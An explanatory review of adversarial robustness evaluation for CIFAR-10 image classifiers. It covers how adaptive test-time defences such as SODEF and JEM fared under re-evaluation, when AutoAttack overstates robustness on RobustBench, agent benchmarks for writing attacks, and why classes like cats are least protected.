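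## Do defences that adapt to each test image survive adaptive attacks?

On CIFAR-10, adaptive test-time defences have mostly failed. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them, and all nine fell 4.7 to 52.5 points below their claimed accuracy. Five were built on networks that were already robust, and none of those five made its network more robust.

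A defence that adapts to each test image runs an optimisation for each image before classifying it. The word "adaptive" has a different meaning in "adaptive attack", which is an attack tailored to a particular defence.

### Changing the image or changing the network

The defence does not know the correct label, so it needs some other quantity A to minimise. Input adaptation changes the image and leaves the network alone:

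1. Start with u = x, the submitted image.
2. Repeat K times: u ← u − η · ∇ᵤ A(u), where η is the step size.
3. Classify u.

Diffusion purification is a relative of this type. Model adaptation keeps the image and changes the network's weights θ, or its hidden state:

1. Start with the trained weights θ.
2. Repeat K times: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ A(x, θ).
3. Classify x with the new weights.

One choice for A is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when the network gives one class most of the probability. TENT, a method for coping with blurred or noisy photographs, minimises it. Minimising entropy is risky under attack, because if the attacker has already brought "dog" to 0.50 and "cat" to 0.40, the easiest way to lower the entropy is usually to make "dog" even more probable.

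TENT and similar methods update the network on batches of unlabelled images and carry the changes over to the next batch, as *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) describes. An attacker's images can therefore affect the labels the network gives to other people's images. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tests such attacks on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. One attack in its comparison reached success rates between 23% and 61%, compared with about 3% without an attack.

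*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021), which adapts both the image and the model, argues that these defences have a "last move advantage" because they respond after the attacker has committed to an image. But a white-box attacker knows the response rule and can try it on any number of candidate images before submitting one. If the rule is deterministic and treats each image separately, the whole defence is a fixed function of the image, like an ordinary network.

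Defences that adapt to each test image are harder to attack with gradients, however. Each adaptation step already contains a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, and over K steps the resulting gradient can vanish or explode.

### Nine defences and the networks underneath

Each row of the table is a defence from 2021 or 2022, listed under its first author. The perturbation limit is 8/255 under ℓ∞, except for Chen's defence, which Croce and colleagues tested at the limit used in Chen's paper. "Static" is the robust accuracy of the underlying network without adaptation. "Transfer" means the attacker makes adversarial images for the static network and submits them to the defence. RayS is a black-box attack that uses only predicted labels.

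| Defence | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Static | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang (SODEF) | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | Transfer of APGD |
| Wu | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | Transfer, APGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Alfarra | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | RayS |
| Hwang | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | APGD with BPDA |
| Mao | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | APGD with EOT |
| Chen | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | APGD with BPDA |
| Shi | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | APGD with BPDA |
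| Qian | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | APGD |
| Yoon | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | APGD with EOT |

In the top five rows, adaptation lowers the static network's robust accuracy by 0 to 5.5 points. A one-point loss, as with Mao's defence, is too small to prove that adaptation does harm, but it means the claimed gain is gone. Under RayS, Alfarra's defence has exactly the same robust accuracy as its static network. This would be expected if adaptation mostly changes the network's confidence and rarely its predicted label, since RayS ignores confidence.

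The bottom four defences all add some robustness, but three of them add less than six points. The fourth, Yoon's, purifies images with a generative model, as DiffPure does, and gains 33.7 points over a network with no robustness. Mądry's adversarially trained network does better, at 44.04%.

No single attack worked best on all nine. Standard AutoAttack is only a starting point here, because its components were designed for static classifiers. Croce and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

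- transfer adversarial images from the static network to the full defence;
- run gradient attacks through the full defence where possible, with more steps, several losses and several restarts;
- use BPDA and EOT where the defence calls for them;
- add black-box attacks, both those that see scores and those that see only labels.

### SODEF: an attack that ignores the defence

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, insert an extra layer between a network's features and its final classification. The features z(0) change over a period T according to a differential equation,

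dz/dt = f(z),

and the classifier reads the result, z(T). Training places the features close to stable equilibrium points, which attract everything nearby. A small disturbance of the features should then die out before classification. SODEF is a borderline member of this family, because it minimises no loss at test time, but it does update its hidden state step by step for each image.

Kang and colleagues tested the layer on a WRN-34-10 that Pang's group had trained with TRADES. These are the accuracies at 8/255:

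| Attack | TRADES network | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08 | 70.90 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| Targeted FAB | 54.18 | 82.92 |
| Square Attack | 59.12 | 62.21 |
| AutoAttack | 53.69 | 57.76 |

SODEF appears to gain four points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the results show one of the standard warning signs of gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is stronger against SODEF than all three gradient attacks, although it was the weakest of the four on the plain network.

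A made-up example with a single feature shows what probably goes wrong. Positive values mean "cat", negative values mean "dog", and the feature follows dz/dt = z − z³, which has stable points at 1 and −1. With T = 5, a cat photograph whose feature starts at 0.3 ends at 0.9998. If an attack lowers the starting value to 0.1, the layer removes nearly all of the disturbance and the feature still ends at 0.998. But lowering it to −0.1 makes the feature end at −0.998, so the layer turns a narrow error into a confident "dog" classification.

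The layer leaves the boundary between "cat" and "dog" at zero but changes the gradient. At a starting value of 0.3, the output changes by only 0.0017 for each unit of change in the input. An attack that extrapolates from this slope, as FAB does, would place the boundary about 600 units away, although the true distance is 0.3. An attacker who removes the layer gets an ordinary gradient, easily finds an image with a value of −0.1, and can submit that image to the full defence.

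Real features have hundreds of dimensions, and SODEF trains a new final layer that moves the decision boundaries somewhat, so not every adversarial image made for the base network transfers to SODEF. Enough transfer to erase its apparent advantage. In the 2 April 2026 copy of RobustBench, a larger version of SODEF built on Rebuffi's WRN-70-16 has 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 66.56% for the base network. Also testing SODEF on APGD images made for the base network lowers its robust accuracy to 64.20%, 2.4 points below that network's. The transferred images fool SODEF on 708 test photographs for which AutoAttack had found no adversarial image. SODEF's clean accuracy is 93.73%, 1.5 points higher than the base network's.

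Kang and colleagues had come close to finding this. They attacked a version of SODEF without adversarial training, using PGD images made for a separate ResNet-18, and its accuracy was 34%, compared with 55.59% under direct PGD. They suggested gradient masking as a possible reason, but argued that SODEF still beat other networks of its kind, which had scored under 4%. Their CIFAR-100 experiment at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 also looks suspicious in hindsight. Extending T from 6 to 8 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 4.33% to 78.80%, while clean and Square Attack accuracy barely changed. In the one-feature example, each additional unit of time divides the slope by about seven.

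The transfer test takes little compute, needs no gradient through the adaptation, and stays within the white-box threat model because the static network is part of the defence. Failing it is enough to show that a defence is not robust, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness, since a defence can correct images made to fool the static network and still fail against images made to fool the whole defence.

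### JEM: refining an image by sampling

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use a classifier's logits z₁, …, z₁₀ for a second purpose. They define the energy of an image as

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

and train the network, called a joint energy-based model (JEM), to give natural images a low energy. At test time, the defence can move an image towards lower energy before classifying it:

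x ← x − (α/2) · ∇ₓ E(x) + noise.

JEM-10 takes ten such steps, JEM-1 takes one and JEM-0 takes none. The steps should help if an attacked image has a high energy and a natural image of the same object lies close by.

The energy does not depend on the correct label, however. With a cat logit of 4, a dog logit of 3 and eight logits of 0, the energy is −4.4. If an attack changes the cat logit to 3.5 and the dog logit to 5, the energy falls to −5.2, which makes the attacked image more natural by the model's measure. There is then no reason to expect refinement to undo the attack.

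Croce and Hein list JEM among the randomised defences in their AutoAttack study, but they handled it differently from the others. They ran the ordinary deterministic attacks on JEM-0 with five restarts, then reused the same images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. So this was a transfer test as well, on the full test set:

| | Clean | Claimed, 8/255 | Measured, 8/255 | Claimed, 4/255 | Measured, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
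| JEM-0 | 92.82 | 19.8 | 6.36 | 50.8 | 42.55 |
| JEM-1 | 92.31 | 41.8 | 8.15 | 67.1 | 45.49 |
| JEM-10 | 90.99 | 47.6 | 9.92 | 72.6 | 47.97 |

At 8/255, ten refinement steps add 3.6 points, not the 27.8 they were supposed to add. That gain could be smaller under an attack aimed at JEM-10 itself.

Grathwohl and colleagues did the original evaluation with some care. They gave PGD the gradients through the sampling steps, averaged over five runs, and used 40 steps and 20 restarts. They also checked that gradient-free attacks did worse. Limited by computation, they tested only 300 images, which gives a margin of error of nearly six points, far less than the gap. At Francesco Croce's suggestion, they also transferred images from JEM-0, and refinement appeared to correct them.

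The two transfer tests probably gave different results because they used different kinds of adversarial images. Grathwohl's group searched for the smallest change that fools JEM-0. This produces images just across the decision boundary, where a slight refinement can restore the label. Croce and Hein's strongest attack, APGD, raises the loss as far as it can within 8/255. Evaluators who transfer images should therefore use the full perturbation limit.

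### Evaluations since 2022

Later work accepts this criticism, at least in principle. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), itself a test-time defence, acknowledges that attacks on most earlier adaptive defences were weaker than attacks on the base model, so the published robust accuracies were too high.

The 2026 CIFAR-10 evaluations of Kai Wang's final layer and the purifier TARO, both described earlier, partly follow the recommendations. Both include tests on transferred adversarial images, but such tests do not replace a strong gradient attack through the complete defence.

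*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes SAFER, which uses randomly altered versions of each image. Combined with TENT, SAFER keeps about 73% accuracy on transferred images from either PGD or AutoAttack. The paper also reports an EOT attack on SAFER itself, and concludes that the robustness holds only against black-box transfer and that a fully adaptive attacker remains an open problem.

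*ATAC* (2025) shows that a defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether the attack accounts for the defence. The method corrects the predictions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and was tested on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 86.27% under PGD that did not account for the correction. Two attacks designed for ATAC reduced it to 5.83% and 11.25%.

### Weaker attackers and the cost of adapting

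A defence that adapts to each test image could treat ordinary and attacked images differently, which might avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. Test-time adaptation also helps with natural disturbances such as noise.

Adapting to each test image also gives some protection against attackers with less knowledge. Under Square Attack, SODEF is 3.1 points more accurate than its TRADES base, but this small advantage depends on the attacker not having the base network, which is available for download. JEM-10 is 79.32% accurate on Square Attack images made for JEM-0, compared with 73.12% for JEM-0 itself. ATAC gives a much larger benefit, with 86.27% accuracy, as long as the attacker doesn't know about the correction.

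Another argument for these defences is that adaptation increases the computation an attack needs, which is true of direct attacks. JEM-10 needs 21 passes to classify an image: a forward and a backward pass for each of its ten refinement steps, and one more for the classification. If the attack averages over five runs, a single PGD step needs more than 100 passes before it starts to compute its own gradient. The attack that brought JEM-10 down to 9.92% needed only two passes per APGD step because it never ran the refinement. The adaptive attacks on ATAC did have to deal with the whole defence, but they took less than 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-100.

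Adaptation runs on every image, attacked or not, and Croce and colleagues found that the nine defences multiplied inference time, in some cases by orders of magnitude. A fair comparison would use the same computation for a larger static network. Going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 takes roughly seven times as much computation per image and adds two to three points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, more than adaptation added to any of the five robust networks in the 2022 study.

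## When does AutoAttack overstate robustness?

AutoAttack overstates robustness most on networks with unusual components. On RobustBench, other attacks have lowered accuracy below the AutoAttack figure by 0.37 to 11.10 percentage points for five such networks, but by only 0.01 to 0.13 points for eleven ordinary adversarially trained ones. These figures compare the AutoAttack and best-known accuracy columns in the 2 April 2026 copy of the leaderboard.

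### Where the two columns differ

The columns differ for 16 of the 99 entries. Eleven of these are adversarially trained networks from three papers by Gowal's and Rebuffi's groups. RobustBench lists these accuracies on the full test set at 8/255:

| Paper | Network | Additional images | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | WRN-70-16 | real | 65.88 | 65.87 | 0.01 |
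| | WRN-28-10 | real | 62.80 | 62.76 | 0.04 |
| | WRN-70-16 | none | 57.20 | 57.14 | 0.06 |
| | WRN-34-20 | none | 56.86 | 56.82 | 0.04 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | real | 66.58 | 66.56 | 0.02 |
| | WRN-106-16 | generated | 64.64 | 64.58 | 0.06 |
| | WRN-70-16 | generated | 64.25 | 64.20 | 0.05 |
| | WRN-28-10 | generated | 60.75 | 60.73 | 0.02 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | WRN-70-16 | generated | 66.11 | 66.10 | 0.01 |
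| | WRN-28-10 | generated | 63.44 | 63.38 | 0.06 |
| | ResNet-18 | generated | 58.63 | 58.50 | 0.13 |

The largest difference is 13 images out of 10,000. All the lower figures come from the developers' own evaluations, which combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. AutoAttack also does this, so both may fail on the same images.

Certificates give a more independent check on AutoAttack. They show that it overstates the robust accuracy of RobustBench's small certified network by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the strongest networks are too hard to verify.

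The other five entries add something unusual to the network or combine several networks:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference | Stronger evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 18.50 | 7.40 | 11.10 | 30 restarts of Square Attack |
| SODEF | 71.28 | 64.20 | 7.08 | images transferred from the base network |
| MeanSparse on Peng's network | 72.08 | 68.94 | 3.14 | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network | 75.28 | 73.10 | 2.18 | APGD with BPDA |
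| MixedNUTS | 70.08 | 69.71 | 0.37 | the developers' adaptive AutoAttack |

AutoAttack works well when the gradient leads towards nearby adversarial images, as it usually does after adversarial training. Gradient attacks with different losses then find mostly the same adversarial images, and adding another attack of this kind finds few more. Components in k-WTA, SODEF and MeanSparse make the gradient unreliable for finding them, and Square Attack's random search is often too short to find the ones that the gradient attacks miss. MixedNUTS shows that an unusual design does not always make AutoAttack overstate robustness by much.

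Ranked by AutoAttack accuracy alone, the two MeanSparse networks and SODEF would be first, third and fifth. RobustBench ranks by best-known accuracy, which puts them second, seventh and sixteenth.

The columns agree for the remaining 83 entries, but this means only that RobustBench lists no lower figure. Evaluators may never have tried a stronger attack on many of these entries.

### Which models RobustBench admits

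RobustBench has three rules that exclude many of the models on which AutoAttack would be unreliable. Croce and colleagues give a reason for each in the paper that introduced the leaderboard:

- **Gradients must in general not be zero.** Defences that round their inputs would need either gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or BPDA, which evaluators have to adapt to each defence.
- **The same image must always give the same output.** EOT may not be enough for a randomised model. Its label for an image can also change between passes, so robust accuracy does not mean quite the same thing.
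- **Classification must not include an optimisation loop.** Gradients through such a loop are difficult or very expensive to compute, and evaluators usually need to design special losses.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules bias the leaderboard towards certain defences. They prefer a narrower comparison with reliable figures, and say they would relax the rules if someone found a standard attack that works on the excluded models.

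The rules do not exclude every component that misleads an attack. MeanSparse, for example, has zero gradients only for values inside its flat zones, so the network as a whole still has a gradient. All five entries in the second table are on the leaderboard despite the rules.

New entries also need a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so that RobustBench's maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a developer's own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified, and can remove it if the developer does not later provide the network.

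### What the automatic warnings detect

AutoAttack warns users when a model appears to break one of the three rules. It also warns them if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks (more than 20 additional images on the full test set). A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a sign of gradient masking.

Croce and colleagues added this warning because Square Attack lowered k-WTA's accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished.

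The warning depends on Square Attack finding images that the gradient attacks miss, so AutoAttack gives no warning if both fail on the same images. A single run of Square Attack can also be weak on a network that masks its gradients, as the k-WTA result shows, so a result can be inaccurate even without a warning. RobustBench lists the warning status as "unknown" for 32 of its 99 entries, including Mądry's original network and TRADES.

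### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

When AutoAttack is unreliable, the usual remedy is an adaptive attack, but adaptive attacks can also be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues studied this in 2020 using thirteen defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, including k-WTA, ME-Net, diversity training, error-correcting codes and EMPIR. Nearly all the original papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third of new defences in 2018 and almost none in 2017.

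Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences. Most added no robustness, since their accuracy under attack was no higher than a baseline model's. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth did not reply.

The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues therefore blame how developers chose and adjusted their attacks, not a lack of good tools.

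They group the lessons into six themes, besides a general preference for simple attacks. The counts show how many of the thirteen defences illustrate each theme:

| Theme | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, or something close to it | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter and target them | 6 |
| Choose an objective that makes the attack easier | 6 |
| Make sure that a higher loss really means a better attack | 5 |
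| Try different search methods and settings | 5 |
| Use a strong attack during adversarial training | 3 |

The requirement that a higher loss means a better attack is easy to miss, because a loss that looks sensible can still rank a failed attack above a successful one. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images. The attacker scores each image against the classifier and against the detector, where positive means success, and maximises the sum. Image A scores 5 and −1, for a total of 4, and image B scores 1 and 1, for a total of 2. Even a perfect search for the highest total would choose A, which the detector rejects, over B, which fools both the classifier and the detector.

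Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have defeated all thirteen defences, and no theme applies to more than seven of them. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to each defence. RobustBench's second table partly supports this, because its five entries needed four different evaluations.

### Automatic search for better combinations of attacks

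*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) proposes AutoAE, a program that automates evaluation by choosing the attacks. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the attack and step count that fool the most additional images per step. It stops when nothing in its pool fools any more images or when the list would exceed 1,000 steps.

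This rule favours attacks that complement each other. If attack A fools 40 images in 20 steps and attack B fools 60 in 100 steps, AutoAE picks A, which gains two images per step. If A already fools 35 of B's 60 images, B would add only 25, or 0.25 per step, and another attack may now be better.

Liu and colleagues prove that the list the search finds fools at least 63% as many images as the best possible list with the same number of steps. This guarantee holds only for the attack pool, network and images used in the search, so it does not extend to a new defence.

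One list was built for each perturbation limit, using 5,000 training images and an older adversarially trained network, and the lists were then run unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench models. For 29 models, including 15 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, they gave a lower accuracy than the lowest known at the time. Fourteen of those 15 reductions were between 0.01 and 0.09 percentage points.

The remaining improvement was 0.46 points, on a network that RobustBench lists at the slightly smaller limit of 0.031. If AutoAE attacked it at the full 8/255, the difference in limits could explain part of the improvement. AutoAE's result was less than 0.1 points below that of AutoAttack alone for 17 of the 20 models. The 2026 leaderboard copy does not include AutoAE's results, so its best-known column is slightly too high for some networks.

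Two of AutoAE's results do not fit this pattern. Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by Rice and colleagues from 67.68% to 64.40%, while accuracy on the other 14 CIFAR-10 models changed by at most 0.04 points. Liu and colleagues built a list specifically for Rebuffi's WRN-70-16 and report 46.3% accuracy at 8/255, 20 points lower than with their general list.

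The 46.3% figure needs independent confirmation. If correct, it would mean that AutoAttack is unreliable even on ordinary adversarially trained networks. However, the special list drew on the same pool of attacks as the general one, and Rebuffi's group had already used most of them in its own evaluation, so a 20-point drop from recombining them is hard to believe. RobustBench still gives 66.56% as the best-known figure.

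AutoAE is a weak test of the claim about adaptive attacks because the 20 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were trained with variants of adversarial training, on which AutoAttack already works well. AutoAE also only selects from existing attacks, so it cannot create a new loss or a substitute for a component that blocks the gradient.

Another problem is that, in the CW loss, the gradient of one logit can overwhelm that of the other and send the attack in a poor direction. Talluri describes an attack called Margin Decomposition, which addresses this imbalance by changing how it uses the loss. It reportedly beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models, but that count does not measure how large the improvements were.

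Talluri's AUTO-ART runs a quick screening test before the compute-heavy attacks. In Talluri's evaluation, its ranking of CIFAR-10 models has a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two rankings order up to about one in ten pairs of models differently. Agreement with AutoAttack is also a limited test, because a screening method could reproduce AutoAttack's mistakes.

### Language models as attackers

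A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, which is closer to what Tramèr's group did by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 51 are research code from 46 papers, and the other 24 are simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness, written to be easy to analyse.

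The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10), and must return altered images within the limit. An attack succeeds if it lowers the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. The evaluators can check this automatically, whatever method the agent used.

The conference version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), adds Claude Opus 4, the newest model named in the results, and a combination of several agents. The success rates in percent, with the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet taken from the earlier version, are:

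| Agent | Simplified code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

Success on the simplified code is a poor predictor of success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 differ by only four points on the simplified versions, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many defences as Sonnet in the research code.

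Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages to see where agents fail. Of the 51 research implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages:

| Stage | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a standard form | 31 |
| Obtain a usable gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out an attack with many steps | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures occurred while running the code, before robustness was tested. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Models could therefore succeed more often just by programming better.

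Programming would not solve the cases in which the agent obtained a gradient that did not lead to adversarial images. The agent never found a correct way around this problem, and Tramèr and colleagues thought this step required human judgement. Giving the agent a published attack on the same defence did not significantly improve its success rate.

A perfect agent might still score below 100%, because some defences may be robust. Mądry's network keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even AutoAttack would not count as having broken it. A successful attack is also weaker evidence than a careful re-evaluation, because some implementations in the benchmark may be simplified or poorly configured.

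The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is too strong. In 2025, agents broke 37% of the research implementations, although they followed a sequence of stages that people had designed for this task, and general-purpose coding agents broke none. These results are too old to show what current models can do, and the rise from 21% to 30% between two models released in the same year suggests that later models could exceed 37%.

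### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues instead argue that AutoAttack's perturbations are unrealistically easy to detect, so a system that checks its inputs could reject many of the images that fool the classifier. If so, AutoAttack may underestimate how safe a classifier would be in practice.

The objection is reasonable for an attacker who runs AutoAttack on the classifier without knowing about the detector. AutoAttack searches for images that change the label within the perturbation limit, and does not optimise them to evade a detector. A white-box attacker would know about the detector and look for images that fool both. High detection rates on standard AutoAttack images are therefore weak evidence of robustness against such an attacker.

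Detectors have a poor record in adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues found that they could evade many detectors by making an image's internal features resemble those of a natural photograph from another class. The features then look normal to the detector, and the classifier mislabels the image.

A detector can also reject unaltered images by mistake. A fair evaluation would attack the detector and classifier together, and report both the accuracy under attack and how many unaltered images the detector rejects.

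## Which classes and images does the average leave unprotected?

Cats are the least protected class in most published tests, and birds, deer and dogs also do worse than average. Under the same attack, one adversarially trained network correctly classified 17% of cat photographs and 66% of automobile photographs. However, some of the misclassified images are not fair test cases, because the attack changed them so much that people misread them too.

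Out of every 100 test images, the leading WRN-94-16 misclassifies 6.3 before any attack and another 20.0 under AutoAttack at 8/255, leaving 73.7 correct. Better accuracy on unaltered images could therefore remove at most a quarter of its errors. Both kinds of error are about half as common as in Mądry's network.

RobustBench lists only averages over all ten classes, which are a poor guide to the weakest class. The network's 73.7% average would be the same if nine classes had 81.9% robust accuracy and the tenth had 0%.

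### Robust accuracy by class

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) measured robust accuracy under PGD for each class. It compared plain adversarial training with the variants TRADES, MART and hypersphere embedding (HE).

| Class | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
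| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
| Airplane | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 41.0 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 51.5 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 | 37.7 | 47.9 |
| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| Average | 52.1 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 60.7 |

Automobiles have the highest robust accuracy and cats the lowest with every method, and the same four classes are always below average. TRADES raises the average by 4.2 points, but automobiles gain 9.0 points and birds lose 1.3.

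*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) measures unevenness by dividing the standard deviation across classes by the average. For the figures above, this ratio is 0.29 for both plain adversarial training and TRADES, and 0.25 for HE. TRADES is more robust overall than plain adversarial training, but its robustness is no more evenly spread across classes.

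Cats are also harder to classify without an attack, but that explains only part of the gap. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared an undefended ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one, using PGD at 8/255. These are the accuracies for the two hardest and two easiest classes:

| Network and test | Cat | Dog | Ship | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
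| Adversarially trained, no attack | 65.2 | 73.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| Adversarially trained, PGD | 17.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 65.7 |

The accuracy gap between automobiles and cats is 9.5 points in the undefended network. Adversarial training widens it to 28.7 points on unaltered images and 48.4 under attack. Of the images that the robust network classifies correctly before the attack, it still classifies 70% of automobiles correctly under attack, but only 27% of cats. With 1,000 test images per class, the margin of error for one class is about three points, so chance cannot explain these differences.

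The weak classes may be weaker than they appear under PGD. Tian and colleagues' variant, Temperature-PGD, rescales the network's confidence before computing the loss. It lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 points on the plain adversarially trained network, but from 60.7% to 50.4% on the HE network, where the drop was concentrated in a few classes. Cats fell from 34.5% to 17.6% and deer from 47.9% to 23.0%, while horses fell by only 3.6 points. Much of HE's apparent protection for cats and deer was therefore due to PGD being a weak attack on that network.

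*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) suggests that the pattern persists in a wider set of leaderboard models. The audit covered 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of them, and automobiles were the strongest in 10 of the 17. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between classes.

These scores come from the network's confidence and involve no attack. An image's score is

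√(π/2) · max(p_y − max_{j≠y} p_j, 0),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Shah and colleagues treat this as a certified ℓ2 distance, but it depends on how they scale the logits. For the photograph with a cat logit of 4, a dog logit of 3 and eight logits of 0, the score is 0.52. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises it to 1.25 without making the classifier any more robust. The scores are therefore better read as a comparison of confidence between classes than as a guarantee, and they can't replace AutoAttack figures for each class.

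### Why are cats so vulnerable?

One explanation is that cats resemble other classes. Tian and colleagues found that networks under attack mostly misclassify animals as other animals and vehicles as other vehicles. The confusion also tends to be symmetric, with cats classified as dogs about as often as dogs are classified as cats. Changing an image's background improved the robustness of the weakest class, so similar backgrounds apparently contribute to the confusion too.

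The choice of network matters much less. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, compared several architectures by how far each class deviated from the average. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between these patterns of deviation was always above 0.93, where 1 means the patterns have identical shape. Changing the optimiser, learning-rate schedule or weight decay also had almost no effect on the pattern, so the cause seems to lie mainly in the photographs.

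Xu and colleagues offer a theory of why adversarial training widens the gap. They consider two classes whose values follow normal distributions, one more spread out and harder to classify than the other. They prove that training for robustness moves the decision boundary further into the harder class.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the easy class have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The attacker can move any point by 1. The boundary with the lowest average error without an attack is at −0.34, and the one with the lowest average error under attack is at 0.24. The error rates, in percent, are:

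| Boundary | Easy class, no attack | Hard class, no attack | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 5 | 12 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.24 | 1 | 19 | 11 | 35 | 23 |

Moving the boundary lowers the average error under attack by about two points. The easy class gets all the benefit, and error on the hard class rises both with and without an attack. A developer who looked only at the average would choose this boundary.

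Researchers disagree about how much of the gap between classes adversarial training creates. Xu and colleagues describe the differences in undefended networks as negligible because every class has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, but no differences could show at that limit. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) tests undefended networks at a range of perturbation limits, finds uneven robustness, and concludes that adversarial training does not cause the weak classes. The two findings are compatible if some classes are harder from the start and adversarial training widens the gap.

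### Protecting the worst class

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), checks each class's errors on held-out images during training. If a class does much worse than average, FRL can give its errors more weight in the loss. It can also attack that class's training images with a larger perturbation limit, up to 16/255. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 under PGD at 8/255:

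| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.4 | 68.8 | 42.3 | 15.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| FRL, weights only | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| FRL, larger limits only | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
| FRL, both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

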